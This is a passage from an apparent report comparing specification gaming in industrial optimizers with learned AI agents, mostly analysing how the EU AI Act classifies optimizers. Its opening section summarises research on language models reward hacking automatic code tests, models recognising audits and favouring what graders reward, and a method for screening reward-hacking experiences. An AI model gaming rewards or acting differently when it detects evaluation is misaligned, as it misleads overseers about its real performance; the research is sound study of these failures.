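Nearly all the industrial cases fall under the fourth row, where the systems do not differ. A planner and an AI safety researcher can learn directly from each other about these failures. The industrial record offers little evidence either way about the fifth and sixth rows, because running a solver safely in a factory for twenty years does not test whether a trained system would pursue the stated goal.

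### Remedies that work for both

People can limit how far a system moves from familiar decisions without knowing its goals. UPS penalized departures from the usual order of stops, and Laidlaw and colleagues penalized unfamiliar situations in training. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a version of this restriction works in their model. If the machine must leave every feature omitted from the score unchanged, any gain in a suitably chosen score is a real gain. They acknowledge that this is hard to arrange when nobody has a list of the omitted features.

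Revising the objective as results come in also works for both. In the recommender example, it is right to pursue revenue and engagement until all four features reach 5, because they add more value for the resources they use. A person who stops the machine at that point gets 20, the best possible total. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that small steps and frequent revision can guarantee steady improvement if the machine never reduces an omitted feature without gaining something in return. Ordinary solvers can break that condition. For example, Louisville's solver could lengthen a wait at school without saving anything, which even a tiny penalty on waiting would have prevented.

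Revision also requires someone to notice the harm, which often doesn't show in the records. Moya and colleagues prove this for language models whose reward comes from an automatic check, such as a set of tests for computer code. Suppose the share of answers that pass rises from 50% to 70%, while the share of passing answers that are wrong rises from 10% to 50%. Correct answers have fallen from 45% to 35% of all answers, but the training record shows only the higher pass rate. The record would look the same if every passing answer were correct, so analyzing it cannot reveal the errors.

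Their remedy is to audit some of the passing answers by checking them with another method. In their experiments, a correction based on partial audits let fewer wrong answers pass and produced more correct ones. Industry can do the same. For example, the airline with the spiralling forecast could close the cheap fare on one flight to uncover the hidden demand. Modifier adaptation uses trial changes at a plant similarly.

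Audits are less reliable when the model can recognize them. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes identified a conflict between the grader and the user as a test. One model favoured the user because it expected graders to reward that. A solver's plan, by contrast, does not depend on whether an auditor will look at it.

### Remedies that depend on a readable objective

The most useful check on a solver is to change one line and run it again. Raising the limit on x₁ in Rajgopal's original problem from 70 to 71 improves the best score from 1,600 to 1,610, so the owners know how much the limit lowers the score and can decide whether to keep it. Most linear solvers report these figures automatically. When the decisions must be whole numbers, as with Boston's buses, the owners have to solve the problem again.

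A designer can change the reward and retrain a learned agent, as Pan and colleagues did, but the new agent may differ from the old one in other ways. If the fault lies in what the agent learned, the reward may need no correction. Training on levels with the coin in different places would probably help the agent that ran past the coin, because those levels would penalize running to the right. More varied training may not remove reward-seeking, since a model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards earns full reward on the new tasks too.

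Inverse optimization has a similar limit. As long as the grader and the developers agree, every choice fits both of their objectives equally well. Højmark and colleagues had to create a disagreement before they could learn anything from the choices.

Some remedies for learned agents change the training itself and have no counterpart in a solver. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes a method that screens an agent's experiences before the agent learns from them. When an experience brings a surprising reward, the method predicts how the agent would turn out with and without learning from it, and scores both versions by the agent's current estimate of what is valuable. It discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. In one test, an agent had to push a box upward, but a faulty button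 gave it five points per press, and it could keep pressing the button only by moving the box down. The screened agent still pushed the box up.

Across seven simulated tasks, the screened agents did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. The method needs some initial experience free of reward hacking, because otherwise the agent's first value estimate would already include the exploit. Random movements were enough for the robot tasks, since they seldom triggered the fault. Opryshko and colleagues had to build a version of the grid-based games with the exploit removed, which a designer can do only after finding the exploit.

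## How does an industrial optimizer come to be classed as low risk?

Most duties in the EU AI Act fall on high-risk AI systems. Their providers, the companies that develop them or have them developed, must manage the risks, document the design, keep logs, make human oversight possible and achieve suitable accuracy. The European Commission's online overview, *AI Act*, divides systems into unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or no risk, with no legal class called "low risk". It states that most AI systems pose limited to no risk.

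An optimizer is high-risk only if it meets the Act's definition of AI and one of two further conditions. The first is that it is a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment, or a safety component of such a product. The second is that its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III.

### Is it AI?

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as recommendations or decisions. The system does not have to learn, but a recital (an explanatory paragraph in the Act's preamble) excludes systems that merely carry out rules defined by people. Optimizers are hard to classify under this definition because people write the objective and the constraints but not the plan. For example, nobody wrote a rule to include vinegar in the diet that RAND's computer produced for Dantzig.

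The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) are the main guide to whether a system counts as AI under the EU's AI Act. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Paragraph 39 describes AI techniques that work from knowledge encoded by people instead of learning from data, including expert systems and "search and optimisation methods". On that reading, the Dutch railway's crew planner was probably an AI system.

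Paragraphs 42 to 45, however, exclude systems that improve mathematical optimization, or that speed up and approximate well-established optimization methods, on the grounds that these do not go beyond "basic data processing". Long-standing use is one sign that a system belongs in this group. Examples of excluded systems include a machine learning model that supplies an optimizer with quick approximations or search strategies, and a satellite system that predicts network traffic with machine learning and then divides power and bandwidth among its transponders.

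Read literally, the exclusion covers aids to an optimizer but not the optimizer itself. But it would be odd for the Act to cover a plain solver and leave out the same solver with a learned shortcut added. The Commission's examples of established optimization methods, linear and logistic regression, don't help, because they fit formulas to data rather than choose plans. The satellite example is more useful to a company that wants to stay outside the Act, because much staffing and inventory software has the same basic design, in which a learned forecast feeds an allocation of scarce resources.

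Other paragraphs exclude very simple forecasts and classical heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding good solutions quickly. The Commission's example of a heuristic is a chess program that searches through possible moves without having learned from data. This example is hard to reconcile with paragraph 39, because the program plainly uses a search method. One of the Commission's examples of a simple forecast is predicting a store's daily sales of a product from an average, so a shop that puts such an average into a standard ordering formula is very likely outside the Act.

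Two provisions in the law itself are hard to reconcile with a blanket exclusion of optimization, though neither makes every solver an AI system. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, gives codes to the kinds of AI that outside assessors may be qualified to check, and one code covers "AI systems based on search and optimisation". The Act also has a separate data rule for high-risk AI systems built without training a model.

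The European Commission says that whether software counts as an AI system can't be determined automatically and that each system needs its own assessment. A company with an ordinary solver can therefore make a reasonable case either way, and it will usually be cheaper to conclude that the solver is not an AI system.

### Is it a safety component?

Under the amended Article 3(14), a component can qualify as a safety component if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A component with another purpose can also qualify if its failure or malfunction would endanger people or property.

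The European Union added two paragraphs to Article 6 that affect optimizers. Paragraph 1a excludes AI systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimization, service efficiency, automation and similar functions. Under paragraph 1b, the exclusion does not apply to any system whose failure or malfunctioning would endanger health and safety. A supplier therefore cannot qualify for the exclusion just by calling its product an efficiency tool.

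Paragraph 1b mentions health and safety but not property, although the definition also covers property. An optimizer that could wreck a machine but not hurt anyone may therefore be classed as low risk if its only job is to improve performance.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give two examples of how to decide whether a system is a safety component. The first is a system that optimizes combustion in a household gas appliance to save energy. Saving energy is not a safety function, but the system is still a safety component if the appliance's design allows a failure to produce carbon monoxide, a fire or an explosion. By contrast, a system that plans heating times around a household's habits is not a safety component if the worst result of a failure is a cold house or a higher bill.

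An optimizer's classification depends as much on the design of the rest of the appliance as on the optimizer itself. Suppose two boilers use identical software to set the mixture of gas and air. One has an independent sensor that cuts off the gas when combustion becomes dangerous, and the other relies on the software to avoid dangerous mixtures. A software failure is much more likely to endanger people if it happens in the second boiler, so the same program could be a safety component in that boiler but not in the first.

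The draft gives other examples of efficiency tools that could qualify. One system times the closing of lift doors. Another chooses where to spray chemicals on farmland, perhaps to use less of them, and could endanger people nearby if it did not adequately account for the people's presence. The spraying system resembles the omissions in earlier cases, but whether a solver that correctly optimizes a faulty specification has "malfunctioned" is a further question. The Commission's list of malfunctions includes incorrect outputs, loss of function, drift and late responses. The Commission does not count purely financial loss, inconvenience or minor declines in service as endangerment, which rules out all the inventory cases.

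The European Commission published the draft for comment on 19 May 2026 and does not appear to have adopted a final version. The draft predates the July amendments, so some passages describe the old law. However, legislators then put essentially the same interpretation of "safety function" into the Act.

### The product has to be regulated too

To be classed as high risk under Annex I, a safety component must belong to a product covered by one of the EU laws listed there, such as those on lifts, pressure equipment, gas appliances, medical devices and vehicles. That law must also require someone other than the manufacturer to check the product before it goes on sale (a third-party conformity assessment).

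A supplier cannot avoid this by selling the optimizer separately. According to the European Commission, an add-on, a software update or a remote service can qualify just as built-in software can. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow approved standards, but choosing that option does not change the classification either. However, under the new Article 6(1c), an outside assessment does not count if the product needs it only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

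Rosters, stock orders and delivery routes are not components of any such product. The case of process plants is less clear. A refinery contains pressure vessels and other regulated equipment, but the refinery as a whole is not a listed product. Software that sends temperature and flow targets to controllers all over the site is hard to describe as a component of one vessel. A burner controller supplied with a furnace would fit that description better.

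### Critical infrastructure

Annex III also covers safety components used to manage critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. The European Commission sets a stricter test for these in its draft guidelines, which require the system to directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. It excludes systems that are merely "supportive, informational, organisational or optimisation-oriented", such as those that optimize efficiency or cost.

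The Commission also reads the entry as applying only when a member state has identified the operator as a critical entity under a separate resilience law. Two water companies could therefore run the same software, with only one of them having a high-risk system.

In the Commission's traffic examples, the classification depends on what the software controls. A system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights is high-risk, but a platform that analyzes traffic to improve its flow is not if it doesn't directly trigger any change in the lights, even though both may well have the same objective.

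The electricity examples are more debatable. A system that forecasts demand to optimize the grid is not classed as high-risk because other systems handle the core safety functions. Another system forecasts imbalances between supply and demand, for instance over 15-minute intervals. The Commission accepts that errors in these forecasts could mislead market participants, affect grid stability and lead to malfunctions in the electricity supply, but does not class the system as high-risk because it sees no direct link to potential harm.

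That conclusion may not hold under the July amendments. The test in Article 6(1b) is whether failure "would endanger health and safety", with no mention of directly protecting infrastructure. A power cut can endanger people. The Commission could reply that a bad forecast doesn't cause a power cut by itself, because operators and protective equipment can intervene. That argument is reasonable for many forecasts, but it depends on the grid, and the draft applies it to the whole category.

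### Shifts and tasks

Annex III has another entry for managing workers. It covers AI systems intended for any of these purposes:

- making decisions that affect the terms of a working relationship, or promotion or termination;
- allocating tasks on the basis of individual behaviour or personal traits;
- monitoring and evaluating performance and behaviour.

The European Commission gives an example of a high-risk system that is explicitly an optimizer. A retail or logistics company uses software to assign shifts, rest periods and on-call times. The optimizer ranks workers for each slot using inputs that include punctuality, missed shifts, ratings, and how often each person accepts offered shifts. It gives the most important shifts to the highest performers. Lower-ranked workers may get fewer shifts, lower variable pay and less predictable hours.

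The part of the entry on tasks does not cover systems that allocate work by neutral criteria tied to the job. The Commission's examples of such criteria are availability, a required qualification such as a forklift permit, and distance from a delivery address. Gap's software relied on stated availability, so it would probably fall outside this part of the entry, despite the irregular hours it produced.

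The part on terms of employment could still cover such a system. The Commission includes working time and rest periods among those terms, and treats a significant change to someone's regular hours as a decision about those terms. It excludes ordinary day-to-day management, such as choosing when people take lunch within a shift. A new roster every week doesn't clearly fit either category. The test is especially hard to apply to people like Navarro, the Starbucks barista, because they have never had regular hours that could change significantly.

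Under this entry, a scheduler's classification therefore depends mainly on the information it uses about people. Adding a punctuality score to a system that produces harmless rosters could make it high-risk, while a scheduler that uses only availability and forecast sales might not be high-risk even if it regularly leaves five hours between shifts. That focus makes sense for a rule aimed partly at discrimination and surveillance, but it makes the classification a poor guide to the quality of the roster.

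Other EU law may still prevent the worst rosters. The Working Time Directive generally gives workers eleven consecutive hours of rest in every 24. Navarro had only five hours between two of her shifts, so her schedule would normally be illegal in the EU whether a person, a spreadsheet or an AI system produced it.

### How the other cases would fare

The table applies the draft guidelines to some of the earlier cases as if they had all happened in the EU and all the software counted as AI. The answers are inferences, since the Commission has not ruled on these systems.

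| Optimizer | High-risk? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch train crew planner | Probably not | It builds a day's work without judging the individuals who will do it |
| UPS route planner | Probably not | It orders stops by cost, time and past routes, unless UPS also uses it to rate drivers |
| Louisville bus timetable | Probably not | It decides when children travel, not which school they attend |
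| Time limits for delivery riders | Yes, if the system rates riders or sets their pay by lateness | It evaluates performance and affects earnings |
| Data-centre cooling | Probably not | It saves energy and does not directly protect the building |
| Refinery operating targets | Usually not | Annex III leaves out oil refining, and the software may not belong to a regulated product |

The Louisville result depends on a fine distinction between assigning pupils to schools and scheduling their buses. The European Commission treats software that assigns pupils to schools as high-risk, even when it is designed to shorten their journeys. A bus timetable can disrupt a family just as badly, but it does not determine access to education in the same sense.

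A footnote to the draft excludes the oil sector from the entry on gas supply, but the entry includes natural gas refining and treatment by critical entities. A natural gas plant and an oil refinery could therefore use very similar optimizers under different rules, though the gas plant's optimizer would be high-risk only if it had a direct protective function.

### A way out for listed systems

A system with a use listed in Annex III can still avoid the high-risk class. Under Article 6(3), the provider may itself judge the system exempt if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of completed human work, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing them, or prepares for a human assessment. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people, meaning it automatically processes personal data to evaluate things like their performance, reliability or behaviour.

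The European Commission considers software that proposes times for job interviews to be low risk. It matches calendars and respects limits such as the maximum number of meetings per day, but has no influence on who gets the job. Drawing up a shift roster may be much the same problem mathematically, but assigning shifts is itself a decision that Annex III is concerned with, while interview times are only incidental to the hiring decision.

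The exemption would be hard to obtain for most optimizers with a listed use. A program that recommends a particular plan does more than prepare for an assessment, and if it substantially changes a planner's draft, it also does more than improve finished work. Having a manager approve every plan does not by itself change the classification, which depends on the system's intended purpose.

The provider of an exempted system must still document its reasoning for the exemption before the system goes on the market, provide the documentation to national authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. The European Union shortened the registration form in July 2026 but kept the requirement to register.

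### Machinery and the new dates

The July amendments also moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A of Annex I to Section B. Products covered by Section B are mostly subject to their own laws instead of the AI Act's detailed requirements. An AI system that stops a robot when someone enters its work area can still be high-risk, but its manufacturer's corresponding duties will be in the Machinery Regulation, once the Commission has added them.

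The Commission's additions must reflect the AI Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, human oversight, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. The European Union said the move would avoid overlapping rules while keeping a consistent level of protection, but whether it does will depend on the additions, which the Commission has yet to make.

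The main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Those for Annex III uses start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than first planned, and those for regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year late. One reason for the delay is a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026.

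Older systems may be exempt for longer. A high-risk system already in use when the duties begin is subject to them only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Planners often add constraints to optimizers, but a routine new constraint probably isn't a significant change as long as the software keeps the same purpose.

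### What remains outside the high-risk class

The Act imposes no duties for an optimizer that is not AI, and very few for one that is AI but not high-risk. The Act's bans on certain practices still apply, and it has transparency rules for systems such as chatbots, but these have little to do with ordering stock or planning routes.

The remaining duty concerns AI literacy. Companies that provide or use AI systems must take measures to help their staff understand them, taking account of what the staff already know and whom the systems affect. The European Union weakened this duty in July. The earlier wording called for a sufficient level of literacy, but companies no longer have to guarantee any particular level. A short course on how a scheduler works might satisfy the duty. The duty does not require the company to examine the scheduler's objective or record when managers override its plans.

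### Delivery platforms have their own rules

The Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, applies whether or not the software meets the AI Act's definition of AI. It applies to companies that organize people's work through a digital platform, such as food delivery and ride-hailing firms. It covers automated systems that take or support decisions significantly affecting those people, including decisions about assignments, earnings and working time.

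Platforms must tell workers the main parameters the system considers and the weight of each. At least every two years, they must evaluate the effects of its decisions, with workers' representatives taking part. They must also assess risks to the health and safety of workers they employ, and may not use automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on them. This last rule does not cover people who are genuinely self-employed.

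These duties fit the Chinese delivery riders' situation better than the AI Act's classes do. If a platform shortened its time limits whenever riders hurried, an evaluation could compare the limits with how long a legal journey takes. But the directive does not cover ordinary shops or warehouses, even those that use similar software to plan shifts.

### Plant safety standards

Engineers in refineries and chemical plants separated safety functions from other functions long before the AI Act. Their main international standard, IEC 61511, distinguishes the basic process control system, which keeps the plant running as intended, from the safety instrumented system, which brings the plant to a safe state when something goes wrong. A real-time optimizer normally belongs with the control system. It may set a higher temperature target, but a separate sensor and shutdown valve should act if the temperature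 becomes dangerous.

The safety system has to be independent enough that a fault in the ordinary controls cannot disable it. Engineers could build the ordinary controls to the safety standard as well, but this would be expensive, and every later change would need much more checking. Keeping the two separate lets a company adjust its optimizer without requalifying the shutdown system each time.

In return, engineers can give the ordinary controls little credit for safety. If a control function also serves as protection, for example by closing a feed valve when pressure rises, they can credit it with reducing risk by a factor of 10 at most. They must also assume that controls not built to the standard will fail dangerously at a rate of at least 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about once in 11 years, however good their record is.

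Suppose such a failure could rupture a vessel, and the company will accept a rupture no more than once in 100,000 years:

0.0876 failures a year ÷ 0.00001 ruptures a year = 8,760

The other protections must therefore reduce the risk by a factor of 8,760. If a relief valve provides a factor of 100, the safety instrumented system must provide a factor of about 88. This falls within the lowest of the standard's four safety integrity levels, which covers factors from 10 to 100. Engineers then have to show that this shutdown function's sensors, logic and valves are reliable enough, and test them periodically.

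The optimizer does not need to meet that level because the calculation already assumes that the ordinary controls will fail. This is a much better reason for treating it as a non-safety function than its purpose of saving money. The reason holds only if the shutdown system is independent and the engineers have identified the dangerous conditions. It also applies only to accidents, because the safety system does not respond when a plant loses profit at a safe operating point.

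An operator that follows the standard by keeping its optimizer separate from its safety system also has a stronger argument that the optimizer is not high-risk under the AI Act. When deciding whether software is a safety component in critical infrastructure, the European Commission would consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm.

### The United States

The United States has no federal law that sorts AI systems into risk classes as the EU does, so its rules depend more on the activity than on the software. Federal process safety rules require companies that handle large amounts of certain dangerous chemicals to analyze the hazards and review that analysis at least every five years, whether or not AI runs the plant. American industry also uses a national version of IEC 61511. Federal wage and hour law sets no general minimum rest between shifts for adults, but scheduling law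 varies from place to place. Oregon, for example, requires large retail, hospitality and food-service employers to give 14 days' notice of schedules. Employees there can be scheduled within ten hours of their previous shift only if they agree, and they must be paid time and a half for those hours. An optimizer can include that extra pay in its objective as a cost of scheduling someone to close one night and open the next morning.

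## Do low-risk classes overlook these failures?

The EU AI Act leaves most industrial optimizers outside its high-risk class. This is a fault only if the high-risk duties would have prevented, at a reasonable cost, harm that nobody else was going to prevent. That condition can be tested on six cases as a thought experiment. Louisville and the Chinese delivery platforms are outside the EU, and the Dutch railway dispute came more than twenty years before the Act. The evidence for the airline spiral comes from theorems and simulations, and the tests of warmer data centres did not involve an optimizer that minimized PUE.

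The sixth case is a hypothetical sewage works. Bacteria there need oxygen to break down the waste, and blowing air into the tanks uses a lot of electricity, so an optimizer can save money by supplying less air. But with too little oxygen, the bacteria can release more nitrous oxide, which warms the climate about 273 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide over a century. Suppose the optimizer saves 1,000 kWh a day, and generating that electricity would have released 200 kg of carbon dioxide. An extra 0.73 kg of nitrous oxide a day would cancel the climate benefit, even though the electricity bill would still be lower.

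### Six cases under the EU rules

The table assumes that all the software counts as AI, which is doubtful for the airline's simple forecast and formula.

| Case | Likely class | Main harm | Who bore it | Would a high-risk duty have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch train duties | Not high-risk | Monotonous work, strikes | Crews and passengers | Probably not; the crews objected before the launch anyway |
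| Airline seats | Not high-risk | Lost revenue | The airline | Probably not |
| Louisville buses | Not high-risk | Late buses, lost school days | Pupils, families and drivers | Quite possibly, through testing |
| Cooling that minimizes PUE | Not high-risk | Wasted electricity | The operator, and everyone through emissions | Probably not |
| Air supply at a sewage works | Not high-risk | Nitrous oxide | Everyone | Probably not |
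| Delivery time limits | High-risk if the system rates riders or sets their pay | Dangerous riding | Riders and other road users | Probably |

The delivery platform, which cuts pay for lateness, is the only one likely to be in the high-risk class. The European Commission gives a similar example in its draft guidelines, a ride-hailing platform that pays drivers less if they complete trips slowly.

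The Commission counts waste water treatment as part of the water supply and classes software that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water as high-risk. But a sewage works optimizer that only decides how much air to blow into a tank does not have that kind of protective role. Similarly, the system that controls a cloud data centre's fire alarms is high-risk, but the one that controls its cooling probably isn't.

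The Commission can add a use to Annex III only if it falls within one of the eight existing areas and threatens health, safety or fundamental rights at least as much as the uses already listed. Systems whose failures only lose revenue or waste electricity would not qualify. School bus timetabling might, if the Commission accepted that it belongs under education.

### Can an optimizer malfunction by working correctly?

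A solver that returns the cheapest plan its constraints permit has followed its instructions. If the plan hurts someone because a constraint was missing, it is unclear whether the solver has malfunctioned. The answer could affect the solver's classification, because software without a safety function is a safety component only if its "failure or malfunctioning" endangers people or property.

In its draft, the European Commission describes two causes of malfunctions: faults within the product, such as a programming error, and outside influences, such as input data in an unexpected format. A wrong objective doesn't fit either description well, because the code contains no mistake and the data arrive as expected.

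The Commission's list of malfunctions supports a broader reading, because it describes effects rather than causes. It includes incorrect outputs, drift, unstable performance, and misclassification that leads to hazardous control decisions. Doyle's regulator would fit, because it can make a plant unstable without any programming error. The airline's decisions drift from flight to flight, but its loss is purely financial, so it does not count as endangerment.

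Calling an output "incorrect" requires a standard. A fire alarm that sounds when there is no fire is incorrect, but a plan can be judged by either its written objective or its purpose. According to a recital to the Act, a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose in a specific context. Louisville's timetable did well on the objective of using fewer buses but poorly on the purpose of improving the student experience.

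Judging outputs by their purpose makes more sense, because the "failure or malfunctioning" test exists to catch dangers that the provider did not intend. The Commission's crop-spraying example gives this reading some support but does not settle the question. It attributes the danger to "not adequately accounting for the presence of nearby persons", which could describe either an objective that includes chemical use but not people, or a camera that fails to detect someone.

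The weakness of this standard is that the provider writes the purpose. Under the Act, a system's intended purpose is the use its provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. A provider could promise "the fewest possible buses" instead of "a reliable bus service", and the same timetable would be correct. A company that builds an optimizer for itself writes both the objective and the purpose, so it can easily make them match.

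The European Commission limits this freedom. National authorities supervise the provider's assessment, and a disclaimer in the terms of service doesn't help a provider whose advertising promotes a high-risk use. These limits do much more to stop providers from hiding what a system is for than to stop them from promising very little.

A programming error could produce any dangerous setting that a correct solver could choose because of a missing limit. If the wrong mixture of gas and air can create carbon monoxide, the software that sets the mixture is a safety component whatever the cause of the mistake. The meaning of "malfunctioning" decides the classification only if the supplier can show that ordinary faults are extremely unlikely, because the Commission requires the likelihood of a malfunction to be more than theoretical. Thorough testing and an independent check on the solver's arithmetic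 might be enough to show this, and a faulty specification would then be the main remaining danger.

The question matters more when engineers list the ways a system could fail. A team that thinks of malfunctions as broken sensors and crashes may never ask what happens if everything works but the objective is incomplete. The Commission could prevent this by adding a clear example to its final guidelines. The Commission planned to adopt them by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

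### What the high-risk duties would add

Some of the duties for high-risk systems are fairly well suited to catching these failures. A provider must document what its system is designed to optimize for and how much the different parameters matter. It must also test the system against measures chosen in advance and appropriate to the system's purpose, and monitor performance after launch. For example, a bus timetable that scores well on the number of buses could fail a test of how many arrive on time.

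However, legislators designed these duties mainly for other problems. The July amendments, in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), list bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, attacks by outsiders and a lack of transparency among the risks that the duties address. A solver with a wrong objective may have none of these faults. Its objective can be read, it gives the same answer every time, and its arithmetic is accurate.

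The delivery case comes closest to being covered by a specific duty. Providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn in use must reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and the riders' time limits involve a similar feedback loop. A provider could argue that a time limit too short for everyone isn't biased, but its general duty to manage foreseeable risks to health and safety would still apply.

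In Louisville, a proper test would probably have shown that the buses could not keep to their schedule. But district leaders already knew that many buses would be late and went ahead anyway, so a legal duty would have helped mainly by giving someone the authority to stop them.

Classing the system as high risk would have helped the Dutch crews little. The AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but the crews already learned of the new rules in time to strike before they took effect. Their duties improved because the Works Council had the right to design an alternative, backed by arbitration, and the AI Act provides no such right. The case is a better test of how the law protects workers than of whether it catches specification gaming.

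Louisville is therefore the clearest example of a gap among the six cases. The harm was serious and fell on people who had not chosen the software. The high-risk duties might have prevented it, but a similar system in the EU would probably not have to meet them.

### Critics of the 2026 changes

EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, published *AI Omnibus deal* after negotiators agreed on the changes in May 2026. It argues that AI built into machinery can affect the pace of work, the allocation of tasks and workers' ability to challenge decisions. EDRi warns that these effects may become harder to capture if suppliers present such systems as tools for optimization or efficiency.

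EDRi's concern is only partly right. Annex III's employment entry applies whatever the supplier calls the system and does not depend on the rules for machinery, so a machine that rates its operators should still be high-risk. But a machine that sets the same exhausting pace for everyone does not judge anyone individually. If its failure could not injure anyone, it may well fall outside the high-risk class, and the concern seems justified there.

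Trade unions objected most strongly to the transfer of machinery out of the Act's main high-risk rules. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, written on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine a forklift whose automatic brake fails to recognize a person, with no record of whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. Manufacturers can rely on technical standards written for the AI Act until the replacement rules are ready, but Ståhl and Romani argue that standards cannot create a protection that the law does not guarantee.

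The loss is smaller than it sounds, because the AI Act's duties for other regulated products do not start before the deadline for the new machinery rules. If the Commission meets that deadline and copies the duties faithfully, workers will lose little. The unions are right to worry that it won't, since missed deadlines were one reason for the amendments.

In a statement that its Estonian member, EAKL, republished as *AI Omnibus deal weakens worker safety protections* (2026), the confederation also called the transfer unnecessary because the Act already had ways to avoid duplicate paperwork. The amendments cite three such provisions, which let manufacturers add AI risks to their existing risk and quality procedures. The legislators answered that machinery is a special case that deserves simpler rules.

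The definition of a safety component was also disputed. industriAll Europe, which represents workers in mining, energy and manufacturing, warned Parliament's lead negotiator that narrowing the definition could in effect deregulate systems that directly affect workers' safety. After the deal, it blamed industrial lobbying for the weaker protection. The final wording is less drastic than the warning suggested, because a system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component, even if its only purpose is efficiency.

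The forklift brake failure is also an ordinary malfunction. Restoring the old machinery rules would help with such failures, but would do little about an optimizer that works without fault toward the wrong objective.

### The case for leaving most optimizers alone

The European Parliament and Council justified the new definition by saying that the old one risked classing more systems as high-risk than the dangers warranted. They also found that complying with the Act had become a heavier burden than expected, partly because technical standards were late. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that more than 110 EU-based businesses were among those who had lobbied for a two-year pause in enforcing the high-risk rules.

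DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, says the amendments are not "a wholesale deregulation". It contrasts software that optimizes a factory's energy use, where a failure may only reduce efficiency, with software that detects dangerous overheating and shuts equipment down. This distinction is sensible for accidents, but it would not identify the sewage works as dangerous, because the energy savings there are real and the harm comes from a gas that nobody measures.

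Cost is a fair objection for small systems. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a Commission estimate that compliance would cost an extra €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. At that rate, a retailer with 20 separate optimizers would pay between €477,000 and €808,000. The cost per system would be unreasonable for a bakery's bread-ordering formula but negligible for a system as expensive as ORION.

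Many owners also have a strong reason to correct these failures themselves. An airline whose revenue has halved, or a retailer that has ordered too many jackets, will want to know why whether or not the law requires it to find out. This argument is much weaker when other people bear the harm. Louisville's district did suffer publicly for its mistake, but a platform can profit from faster deliveries while its riders take the risks.

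Defenders can also say that most of the harm is reversible. A school district can restore its old timetable and make up lost days, and a railway can rewrite its duties. The delivery case is the exception, because nobody can undo a fatal collision.

### How much other laws cover

Other laws cover some of these harms. A 1989 EU directive on health and safety at work requires employers to adapt work to the individual, with particular attention to relieving monotony. It already applied when the Dutch railway introduced its monotonous duties in 2001, but the crews got better ones by striking and negotiating. This suggests that a general legal requirement achieves little unless someone can enforce it.

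The EU's new product liability rules cover software sold from 9 December 2026. A product is defective under these rules if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, so an injured person would not have to show that an optimizer had technically malfunctioned, or settle whether a wrong objective counts as a malfunction. But the rules compensate people only after they are harmed, and they do not cover an airline's lost revenue or a parent's missed afternoon of work.

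Environmental law covers the two energy cases imperfectly. Larger data centres in the EU must report their total energy use and the energy used by their IT equipment. A regulator could therefore notice total energy rising while PUE improved, although more computing would look similar. New EU rules on waste water call for monitoring of nitrous oxide at larger treatment works, but allow calculations instead of measurements. A calculation based on the number of people served would give the same figure before and after an optimizer cut the air supply.

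### Why so few failures reach the record

The AI Act will produce little evidence about how often low-risk optimizers cause harm, because it requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities only for high-risk systems. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

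The definition covers any "incident or malfunctioning", so the provider of a high-risk system could not avoid reporting a death by showing that its solver had worked correctly. The law is better drafted here than in the definition of a safety component. But a failure like Louisville's would go unreported in Europe, because the bus optimizer would probably not be high-risk and a week of lost school might not count as a serious incident. Even for listed uses, the classification rules do not apply until December 2027, so the reporting duty will cover almost nothing before then.

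Public collections such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor accept a wider range of cases, but they draw heavily on news reports. An optimizer's failure will appear there only if somebody notices it, traces it to the software, considers the software AI and tells the public. An airline in a spiral may never notice the failure. A company whose planners catch a bad roster and add a constraint has no reason to tell anyone.

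The number of recorded cases is therefore very weak evidence of how many failures occur. Ten published cases could mean twenty failures if half of all failures become public, or a thousand if one in a hundred does.

No regulator's reporting system uncovered any of the real cases among the six. They came to light through a strike, a disastrous first day of school and a magazine's interviews with riders, all of which are more likely to reveal visible harm. Sources like these would not reveal a slow loss of profit at a chemical plant, like the one in the earlier example.

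### Cheaper remedies

An owner could get some of the benefit of the high-risk duties by writing a page or two of notes before the launch on what the objective leaves out and how to measure it afterwards.

| Optimizer | What the objective leaves out | What to measure after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Train crew duties | Variety | Repetition in each person's work over a month |
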